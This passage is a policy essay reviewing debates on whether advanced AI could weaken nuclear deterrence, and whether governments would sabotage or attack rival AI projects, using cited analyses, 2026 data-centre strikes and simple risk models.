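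Submarines could respond by changing their depth, speed or patrol areas. Goldstein and Salib point out that physics limits how much useful sound travels through churning seawater, no matter how capable the listener is. Iskander Rehman, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, suggests that a navy could also send out underwater drones that imitate its submarines. Fearon relays the idea that, if the oceans did become transparent, the submarines could be moved to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy hunters couldn't follow.

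The United States came close to undermining the Soviet deterrent in the 1980s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says it could track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. The Soviets then built quieter submarines and kept more of them in defended waters near home. Rehman expects AI to speed up this contest between hiders and finders rather than end it, and expects any lead to be short and hard to judge.

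Mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. Satellites and AI that analyses their images could make launchers much easier to find, while tunnels and decoys would make them harder to find. But Russia and China keep most of their launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so Pimpale thinks a surprise attack then would be more feasible than an attack during a crisis. The two countries could keep more launchers on the move, but that would cost more, create more chances for an accident and possibly lead a rival to think they were preparing for war.

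### Disrupting command and control

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from being given or received. It might hack the communications, kill the leaders or confuse the sensors that warn of an attack. The disruption would have to reach every launcher that could still fire. As Fearon notes, it would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

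Governments can make this harder by keeping nuclear systems off outside networks and giving the people at each end printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib add that much of the technology is too old and simple to hack easily. (A British prime minister also writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.)

Launch on warning is more vulnerable, because an attacker only has to delay the decision. Pimpale says that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. A delay threatens missiles in silos much more than those on submarines, which can be fired later.

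AI could also help the defender. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the American Joint Staff, argues in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could speed up early warning by comparing sensor readings with past launches. He thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is modest compared with the danger in today's partly automated systems. Another contributor, Ankit Panda, stresses that organisational problems and misperception have caused some of the worst nuclear scares, so better software wouldn't be enough.

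### Missile defence against a weakened reply

Missile defence becomes much more useful after a first strike, because it has fewer warheads to stop. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If their failures were independent, firing all 44 at three warheads would almost certainly stop them. But if the first strike missed a submarine carrying twelve single-warhead missiles, there would be about an even chance that at least one warhead got through. If there were instead three warheads, each with nine convincing decoys, the chance that at least one warhead got through would be about 70 per cent.

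To deal with larger numbers of missiles, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which AI might make affordable by automating most of the design and engineering. In a simplified example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the attacker does instead.

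Those prices are only illustrative, and they don't account for the interceptors' orbits. At any moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world. If only one in fifty were within reach of a launch, each extra missile in the same salvo would require fifty more interceptors. Those would cost $5 million, which is again more than the missile would cost.

Fearon expects a threatened country to find other ways to deliver its warheads too. It could use missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities in advance. He notes that Ukraine relied on smuggling for its drone attack on Russian airfields, so the idea is less far-fetched than it sounds. He thinks an AGI would need something close to mind control to detect every such plot, and that if it had that power, missile defence would be a minor worry.

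### Could the defender keep up?

Each side can imagine a way to counter the other's last move, so much depends on how quickly each can act. AI could find a weakness in a navy's submarines much faster than the navy could replace them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States started building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, is due to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century.

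The attacker would also have to build what it needs for the attack, which Pimpale estimates would take two to five years after it gained a sufficient AI lead. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at only seven months. Unless the lead grew a great deal, the country behind would have similar AI long before the attacker was ready. The lead could grow if AI took over AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could easily turn such a lead into dominance, since today's AI companies can't reliably stop a determined government from stealing their models. They also think a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead, rather than one.

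Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could speed up all military innovation and might produce weapons that nobody today can foresee. No list of countermeasures can fully answer this argument. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he says, then no policy can protect against it, and destroying all such research everywhere would make more sense than racing to build it. He instead tries to set some limits on what AGI could do. For example, it couldn't predict a general's private coin toss or work out the course of a war from information it doesn't have.

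Fearon gives persuasive reasons to doubt that prediction could be perfect, but an attacker might settle for good odds. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a country that didn't adapt, and that how well it adapted would depend on its politics and institutions. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence. That seems right for superintelligence, but Fearon has the better case for AI that is only somewhat ahead of a rival's.

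### What a frightened leader might do

A leader could be afraid without knowing which side of this debate is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival could find a country's weapons might undermine deterrence. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, writes that a state might then feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

The least drastic response is to build more weapons. A state with 600 warheads instead of 300 would have six left, rather than three, after a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of them. But its rival might then build more too.

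A leader could also put forces on higher alert and plan to launch on warning. This makes them harder to destroy on the ground, but leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to decide, and that manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. At the meeting that led to the Federation of American Scientists report, one panellist argued that slowness is useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to work.

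Goldstein and Salib think a sufficiently frightened government might let officers launch without the leader if its main fear is that he will be killed before he can order a reply. It might even build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. In their view, either measure would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely.

According to AI Frontiers, leaders are very unlikely to let AI make nuclear decisions, because politicians trust their own judgement too much and autocrats are even less inclined to share power. A study of more than 9,000 of the Chinese military's AI-related requests for proposals found none for nuclear decisions. American law calls for a human in the loop, as did Biden and Xi in 2024. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this restraint would hold in every nuclear power. A vain leader has good reason not to hand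 a decision to a machine while he is alive, but less reason to reject a "dead hand", an automated system that would act only after he was gone and might deter anyone from killing him.

Striking first is the most dangerous response. As Ellsberg's critical risk implies, it could make sense only if the leader thought an attack was likely anyway, as he might in a crisis. But uncertainty might hold him back because, as Fearon points out, a government unsure whether hackers have got into its systems can't be confident that any complicated attack will work.

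### Are governments already reacting?

Governments already act on fears that their deterrents could fail, though older technology causes most of those fears. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says Russia and China have spent well over a decade adapting their forces so they can retaliate despite American precision weapons and missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences. It also reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if an attack has cut off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

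China's behaviour fits the pattern too. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) says China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos as it shifts towards launch on warning. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* finds that Chinese writers consistently want more survivable forces, and argues that recent Israeli and Ukrainian strikes have shown how vulnerable such forces can be. But it notes that silos are a poor way to survive a disarming strike, so survival may not be China's only aim.

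There is little evidence that AI has caused any of these changes, but they suggest how leaders might react if they came to fear AI. Russia began work on ways around American missile defences even though those defences could have stopped only a tiny fraction of its warheads.

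## Would leaders risk war over a rival's AI project?

Leaders would probably spy on a rival's AI project and might well sabotage it in secret, as some have done with nuclear and missile programmes. An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres is much less likely in peacetime. A leader would have to be convinced that the project was about to give the rival a decisive strategic advantage and that an attack would stop it, and would have to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. The danger would be greater if the United States and China were already fighting, most plausibly over Taiwan.

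### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument that leaders would attack comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who call the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a government has two reasons to threaten a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

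The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage of training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce an AI model. The most severe threat is a physical attack on data centres.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds steps to the escalation ladder. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that China is trying to stop an American project. After cyberattacks, China might secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up data centres. The next steps are frequent assassinations of AI researchers, conventional missile strikes and small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. In the last step, China would explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks these actions become much less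 likely as they become more severe.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a government threatens to damage a rival's AI project while it is still under way, rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison describes the threat fairly, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its case is a poor guide to whether anyone would carry out the threat against China or the United States.

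Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss their escalation ladders in advance and let each other see into their data centres, so that sabotage is less likely to escalate. Someone could reject that plan and still think leaders would attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make a similar prediction, starting from the case for an American race. They accept its premises that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this, then ask what China and Russia would do if they believed it too. Supporters of a race have given both countries reason to worry. Dario Amodei, for example, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

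An attack to stop a rival's AI project would have to come before the project was finished. A rival that could still be deterred afterwards wouldn't have a decisive advantage, and if it couldn't be deterred, it would be too late to act. A leader who accepted this reasoning would feel that time was running out, as Begin did before the Israeli raid on Osiraq.

This argument works against anyone who wants to race, because the stronger the case that superintelligence will be decisive, the more reason rivals have to attack. It is less useful as a forecast, because real governments may be less rational or less well informed than the argument requires. Katzke and Futerman also mention Russian military planners' interest in limited nuclear strikes and doubts about China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Both give reason to think rivals have the means to attack, but neither is about AI.

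### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash judge the pressure for preventive war by four factors: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what losses it would bring and whether conflict seems inevitable anyway. In the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they still conclude that war is unlikely.

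A simple inequality can show how the four interact. Suppose a leader thinks there is a chance *p* that the rival's project will let it dominate his country, which would be a loss of *L*. An attack has a chance *e* of preventing this, and costs *C* even if it stays small. Nuclear war would be a loss of *W*. Its chance is *n* if he attacks and *m* if he waits. He does better by attacking when

$$peL > C+(n-m)W$$

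The left-hand side combines the expected shift in power with how well force would work. The right-hand side contains the costs, which matter less if the leader thinks war is likely anyway. The table shows how much nuclear risk he would accept when *W* is 100.

| What the leader believes | Highest nuclear risk he would accept in attacking |
|---|---|
| Even chance of domination (a loss of 50); attack has a 30% chance of working and costs 1; no risk of nuclear war if he waits | 6.5% |
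| The same, but only a 10% chance of domination | 0.5% |
| The same as the first row, but the attack has a 5% chance of working | 0.25% |
| The same as the first row, but the attack has a 90% chance of working | 21.5% |
| The same as the first row, but the attack costs 5 | 2.5% |
| The same as the first row, but a 10% risk of nuclear war even if he waits | 16.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone can take superintelligence seriously and still expect leaders to hold back. A leader has little reason to risk nuclear war over a rival's project unless he believes both that the project is a serious threat and that an attack would stop it.

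### Would leaders believe that AI was decisive?

Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter says the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Even people who have thought hard about it disagree on how much power AI would give a country. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. That country couldn't bind itself beforehand not to use the advantage, so Delaney thinks it might be rational for its rivals to attack first. One reader replied that, after studying the question, he put the chance of such an advantage below 10 per cent because so few of the imagined weapons would reliably defeat a nuclear deterrent.

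In the table, lowering *p* from 50 to 10 per cent cuts the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 6.5 to 0.5 per cent. So whether a leader would consider an attack could depend on an argument that specialists haven't settled.

Another reader thought superintelligence would mostly look like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that emerged slowly. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction at first, and if the reader is right, they would have little reason to stop.

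The risk of an attack also depends on how quickly AI improves, according to Delaney. China may not notice a very sudden improvement in time to attack, and if AI improves slowly, China may keep up and have no need to. An attack is most likely if AI takes off over months or years. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be working on something else when the Americans succeed.

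Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake, and that many American security analysts already understand these arguments. They assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. This is a good reason to expect governments to plan for sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect war. An agency can prepare a cyberattack without its president believing in superintelligence, but the president would need a very good reason to order missile strikes on China.

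### Would an attack work?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers would have an easier task, because the most advanced AI depends on a small number of huge data centres that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. Both claims could be true, since a single well-placed piece of malware might wreck one company's training run, but it would take a war to destroy a country's whole capacity to build advanced AI.

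An attacker would also have to know what was going on inside the data centres. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, as Delaney notes, but not what it is computing or how capable the resulting AI is. Companies that keep their best models to themselves will make those things harder to find out. The critics of MAIM doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

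Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that a competent spy agency could learn a great deal. The first point fairly defends their proposal but makes the danger look worse, since they accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake.

Critics also object that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Kennedy had photographs of launch sites during the missile crisis, but a government could keep adding AI chips and running slightly larger training runs without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence,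 worries that superintelligence could then follow within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the gap at months to years.

Full automation of AI research would be a clear line if it arrived all at once, but Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI companies. Where to draw the line between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them would be a matter of judgement.

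Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO's borders, whose pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down. Vague threats probably can deter, though Russia or China may have had other reasons for not shutting down the American power grid. A leader is also more likely to cross a vague line without knowing it.

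The hardest objection for MAIM concerns what sabotage would achieve. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth *V* to it, the chance of sabotage is *s* and sabotage brings an extra penalty *K*. It should keep going unless

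$$s>\frac{V}{V+K}$$

If sabotage only destroys the project, *K* is zero and no chance of sabotage short of certainty would make stopping the better choice. If the extra penalty is half of what success is worth, the chance of sabotage must exceed two-thirds. If it is four times as much, 20 per cent is enough. To deter a determined racer, then, MAIM needs the threat of something worse than a broken data centre, and a wider war is the obvious candidate. (A promise that the rival would slow down too could also make stopping more attractive.)

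Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would help even against a government that refused to stop. That government would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. If it also rejected inspections, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions and could consider harsher steps.

Even a short delay might matter in a close race. If Chinese sabotage set the Americans back six months, the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates would shrink to one month. But if American sabotage then set China back by the same amount, the lead would return to seven months, and both countries would have lost half a year for no gain, much as in Root's simplest model.

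### What an attack could cost

A missile strike on the American mainland could start a nuclear war even if the missiles carried ordinary explosives. Delaney notes that China doesn't seem able to launch its long-range missiles in a way the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. An American president might have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed.

Cyberattacks are safer, but they could make a later crisis worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win a war, even though one of them was badly placed to fight it. Sabotage can discourage a project without being traceable, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but an untraceable attack is also easy to blame on the wrong country.

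The two sides might not agree on who started the conflict. Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the attempt to dominate everyone else, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. If a Chinese leader ordered a strike on an American data centre to prevent an attack, the American president would probably see the strike as unprovoked.

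Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over AI, but see the Cuban missile crisis as a warning that they might. The warning is weaker than it seems, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. That is more like putting pressure on a rival and hoping to keep the situation under control than like bombing its data centre.

The Cuban missile crisis also shows the risk of drawing red lines in public, which Kennedy came to regret. A president who announced that he would never tolerate fully automated AI research in China could likewise have to choose between a confrontation and looking weak. Private warnings would leave him more room to change his mind.

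The damage a country would expect to suffer also helps explain Burdette and Demelash's finding that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. A country that already had AGI might be able to find targets more accurately and block more of the retaliation. Its leader would also have seen what the technology could do, and would be less likely to dismiss a rival's version as science fiction. He would still have to worry about the rival's nuclear weapons, unless AGI had made them useless.

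Russia has a weak AI industry, so it has little to lose if both sides sabotage each other's projects, and it has a very large nuclear arsenal. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack, because China can still hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, though the war would still have to be worth Russia's own destruction.

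### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Some governments have begun to attack data centres, though none is known to have done so to stop superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

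Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened American companies including Microsoft and Google, and the next day another strike reportedly hit Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests three likely motives for the strikes: scaring investors away from the Gulf states, warning anyone who helped the American military, and disrupting daily life. It says Iran was highly unlikely to have known whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. Iran went ahead anyway because it could achieve most of its aims without knowing. A leader trying to stop one particular AI project would need to know much more.

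In early October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will find hard to replace because of sanctions. Mint's *Decoded* reports that Ukraine then hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was building.

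Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has destroyed or disabled Russian AI hardware, and Russia hasn't responded with a nuclear weapon. That weakens the argument that striking a civilian data centre is unthinkable. But Ukraine and Iran were already at war. Ukraine was in its fifth year of fighting Russia, and an American and Israeli attack had just killed Iran's Supreme Leader. A Chinese or American leader who bombed the other's data centres in peacetime would be starting a war between nuclear powers.

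Data centres turned out to be easy to damage and slow to recover. In the Gulf, drones damaged the sites, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Six months later, Amazon still couldn't restore data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. But most customers had used backups or copies to move their work elsewhere. A government could similarly protect an AI model by keeping copies in several places, though it would still need enough working chips to continue training it.

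The main response so far has been to regulate data centres as critical infrastructure, like power stations. RUSI notes that the European Union, Britain and the United States already do this, and expects pressure on other governments to follow. More protection would make sabotage harder, but it might also lead a rival to think it has to attack before the defences are finished.

### How a Taiwan crisis could join chips, AI and nuclear weapons

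The risk of starting a war gives a leader less reason to hold back if he thinks one is coming anyway, or if one has already begun. This is why Taiwan's disputed status and chip factories matter so much to the argument.

A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would slow American AI without an attack on the United States. China would suffer too, but American export controls already deny it many of the best chips, so it has less to lose from a halt in Taiwanese chip production than it once did. Xi could order a blockade for reasons unrelated to AI and still count the damage to American AI as a benefit. American officials might be unable to tell which motive came first.

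A blockade would be a poor way to stop a project at the last minute, however, because it wouldn't affect chips already in American data centres. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and normally add 100 a year, but a blockade cuts that to 20. A project that needs 200 units would take five years instead of one, but a project that needs only 110 would be ready in six months instead of about five weeks. A leader who wanted to use Taiwan to prevent superintelligence would therefore have to act early, when he had the least evidence that superintelligence was coming.

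If the United States tried to break the blockade and fighting began, data centres might become ordinary targets. Delaney expects attacks on American soil to seem less outlandish once the two countries are fighting over Taiwan. Both sides would also use AI to find targets and plan operations, so a strike on data centres meant to weaken the other side's army could look like an attempt to win the AI race for good.

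AI rivalry could make either side more willing to risk nuclear war over Taiwan. In the CSIS war games, fear for the Communist Party's survival pushed the China team towards nuclear weapons. Real Chinese leaders would have even more reason to gamble if they also thought that defeat would leave the United States as the only country with superintelligence. An American president might accept more risk to defend Taiwan if he thought he was also protecting the US lead in AI.

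The link could also make leaders more careful. Both countries use Taiwanese chips, directly or indirectly, and a war would probably wreck the factories. China couldn't count on capturing them in working order, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI, so a war there wouldn't necessarily show that anyone was willing to fight over superintelligence.

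### What players do in AI-race games

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who have run 43 games over four years report that racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, which fits the idea that governments would start at the bottom of the MAIM ladder.

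The game is about a future in which AI transforms the world, so the players can hardly ignore that possibility, whereas a real president could ignore it for years. The results are therefore better evidence of how people might compete once they believe in transformative AI than of whether they would come to believe in it.

In one run of another exercise, the designers gave the United States leaders who were unusually alarmed about AI, and those leaders arranged an international pause. In a second run, the alarmed leaders were Chinese and also refused to accept American dominance. They had less leverage, and the AI systems in the game won. Two runs are very little evidence, but they illustrate a problem for MAIM, because the country with the strongest motive to stop a project may not have the power to do it.

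RAND has also explored a scenario called Two Moonshots in its exercises with simulated presidential advisers. These exercises are more useful for finding out what options a president might hear than for finding out whether Xi would back down.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the argument for MAIM. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give

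$$0.7\times0.6\times0.6\approx0.25$$

The first number is fairly high because Delaney expects China to learn much more about AI as its effects appear in the real world. The second is lower because attacking would require a radical change in Chinese policy, though the case for it seems strong in theory. For the third, he thinks most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. A president could also claim to be slowing down for safety reasons, so that it didn't look like surrender. But the president might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

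The 25 per cent is the chance that sabotage works and the United States gives way. The chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't give way matters more for nuclear risk, and is about 17 per cent on Delaney's numbers. The table shows how both results change when one estimate changes and the others stay the same.

| Estimate changed | China attacks | China attacks and the US yields | China attacks and the US doesn't yield |
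|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| China expects to lose its power: 30% | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| China expects to lose its power: 90% | 54% | 32% | 22% |
| China then attacks: 30% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| China then attacks: 90% | 63% | 38% | 25% |
| The US then yields: 30% | 42% | 13% | 29% |
| The US then yields: 90% | 42% | 38% | 4% |

"Attacks" here includes any cyberattack that causes a long enough delay, so the 42 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of missile strikes.

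In practice the estimates wouldn't stay the same. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose the chance that the United States yields falls to 30 per cent, and China sees this and becomes half as likely to attack. The chance of an attack that the United States resists is then about 15 per cent, rather than the 29 per cent in the table. A reputation for toughness could therefore prevent some attacks but make any that still happened more dangerous.

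The first and third estimates are probably connected as well. Evidence that convinced Chinese leaders that superintelligence was decisive would probably convince American leaders too, which might make them less willing to give it up. Conversely, if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to back down, they might never start the race. China would then have no reason to attack, because the threat alone would have worked.

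Even if the United States resisted an attack, there would usually be room to stop before nuclear war. A president could repair the damage, sabotage a Chinese project in return or bomb a few targets in the hope that China would go no further. The risk from this route would be a little under 2 per cent if one in ten of these confrontations ended in nuclear war, and about 8 per cent if one in two did. There are no past cases to help judge which is closer.

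## What would make leaders less willing to run the risk?

Leaders would probably accept less nuclear risk over AI if they thought their country could cope with losing the race. A country's own defences are more likely to convince them of that than a rival's promises. Inspections and hotlines can also help, but mostly when leaders already want to avoid a fight.

In the earlier example of an attack on a rival's AI project, the leader would accept up to a 6.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. He saw a 50 per cent chance of domination, thought it would be half as bad as nuclear war, and gave the attack a 30 per cent chance of working. Halving any one of those estimates cuts the acceptable risk to 2.75 per cent, and halving two cuts it to about 0.9 per cent. If he halved all three, the attack wouldn't be worth ordering even with no nuclear risk. Several partly effective measures could therefore combine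 to greatly reduce the risk a leader would accept.

### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this restraint. It wouldn't require the United States to stop building powerful AI. The motive is self-interest, since a preventive war with a country like China would be terrible for Americans even if the United States won.

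One objection is that nobody could hold a dominant state to its promises. Breaking a promise usually damages a government's reputation, but a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not care. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to China either. In Patell and Guest's model, the threat of a lost reputation restrains an aggressive government only if the loss is at least as large as the gain from domination. For example, a loss of 5 would not restrain a government that would gain 40 from domination.

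An expensive gesture of goodwill wouldn't solve this, because China couldn't tell from it whether the US government was peaceful or planned to dominate everyone later. Suppose the gesture would cost the United States 5 and prevent a war that would cost it 20. A peaceful government would pay, but so would one that planned to dominate, because it has even more reason to avoid a war now.

A deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its word could work better. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. In the example, chips worth 35 would make up the difference. But AI might make the United States so rich that it could easily afford to lose the chips, or so strong that it could take them back. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons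 that would refuse to work inside a rival's borders, but the rival would have to be sure the United States had no others. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything this drastic today.

They also suggest milder steps, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A consultation requirement might not reassure a rival very much, since Trump's administration maintained that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Some steps could even backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think that such weapons were on the way.

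Restraint looks more promising when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 60 per cent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage and, if it can, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it. If he is certain that the Americans would use it against China, he would accept a nuclear risk of 3.5 per cent to stop them. If he thinks there is an even chance that they would, he would accept 1.25 per cent. If he thinks the chance is one in five, he wouldn't attack at all. An American promise not to use the advantage against China might therefore change his mind even if he didn't fully believe it, and it might only have to last until China caught up.

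History gives little reason to think that rivals will trust promises from whoever is ahead. Stalin didn't trust the Baruch Plan, and Gorbachev stopped letting Reagan's missile shield hold up a deal on missiles in Europe because he had come to think the Soviet Union could cope with it, not because he believed Reagan's promise to share it.

### Being able to cope

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to get through the AI race safely whatever course it takes, rather than try to win it or slow it down. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disable, so rivals would have less to gain by attacking it. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, which should make falling behind less frightening.

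Frelinger and Mueller draw on changes that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* uses the same comparison, likening resilience to second-strike capability. A country might spread its AI work over many sites and keep enough spare capacity to recover from sabotage.

This would be expensive, and the country would have to pay whether or not anyone attacked. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that an attacker can pick whichever weak point is left. Cheap attacks are especially hard to discourage this way, because a cyberattack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even if it will probably fail. The companies that own most of the data centres may also refuse to pay for spare capacity they don't expect to need. But governments have other reasons to want better protection. The American Security Project's *Securing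 the Stack* (2026) calls for it because AI now supports so much government and military work that an interruption could disrupt vital services.

The historical evidence is stronger for resilience than for promises. In 1964 American officials decided against attacking China's nuclear programme partly because China could rebuild it and partly because they thought they could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal. But unfinished defences can give a rival a reason to attack early, as when Marco Rubio argued that Iran was building a "shield" around its nuclear programme. Defences against AI-enabled weapons could also frighten a rival if they seemed likely to block its nuclear retaliation, as Reagan's planned missile shield frightened Gorbachev.

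### When knowing more helps

Sarah Kreps, in her own essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. On this view, more openness should make miscalculation less likely. But openness can also alarm a leader who was calm because he didn't know how close his rival was.

Suppose a leader thinks a rival's project is equally likely to have a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of leading to domination. The average is 50 per cent, so he would accept a nuclear risk of up to 6.5 per cent to stop it. If he knew the true chance, he would accept up to 12.5 per cent if it was the higher one and 0.5 per cent if it was the lower. When an attack carries a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war, knowing the true chance makes him less dangerous, because he attacks only if it is 90 per cent instead of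 in both cases. When the risk is 10 per cent, knowing makes him more dangerous, because he attacks if the chance is 90 per cent, whereas otherwise he wouldn't attack at all.

Governments also have reasons not to let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government could use what they learn to attack or to gain an advantage in an arms race. Often no set of inspections meets both conditions.

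In their model, a state that cheats has a chance *λ* of finishing its weapon in each period. If it doesn't finish, the other side has a chance *τ* of catching it. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides together, *G* is what the cheat would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, an agreement can hold only if

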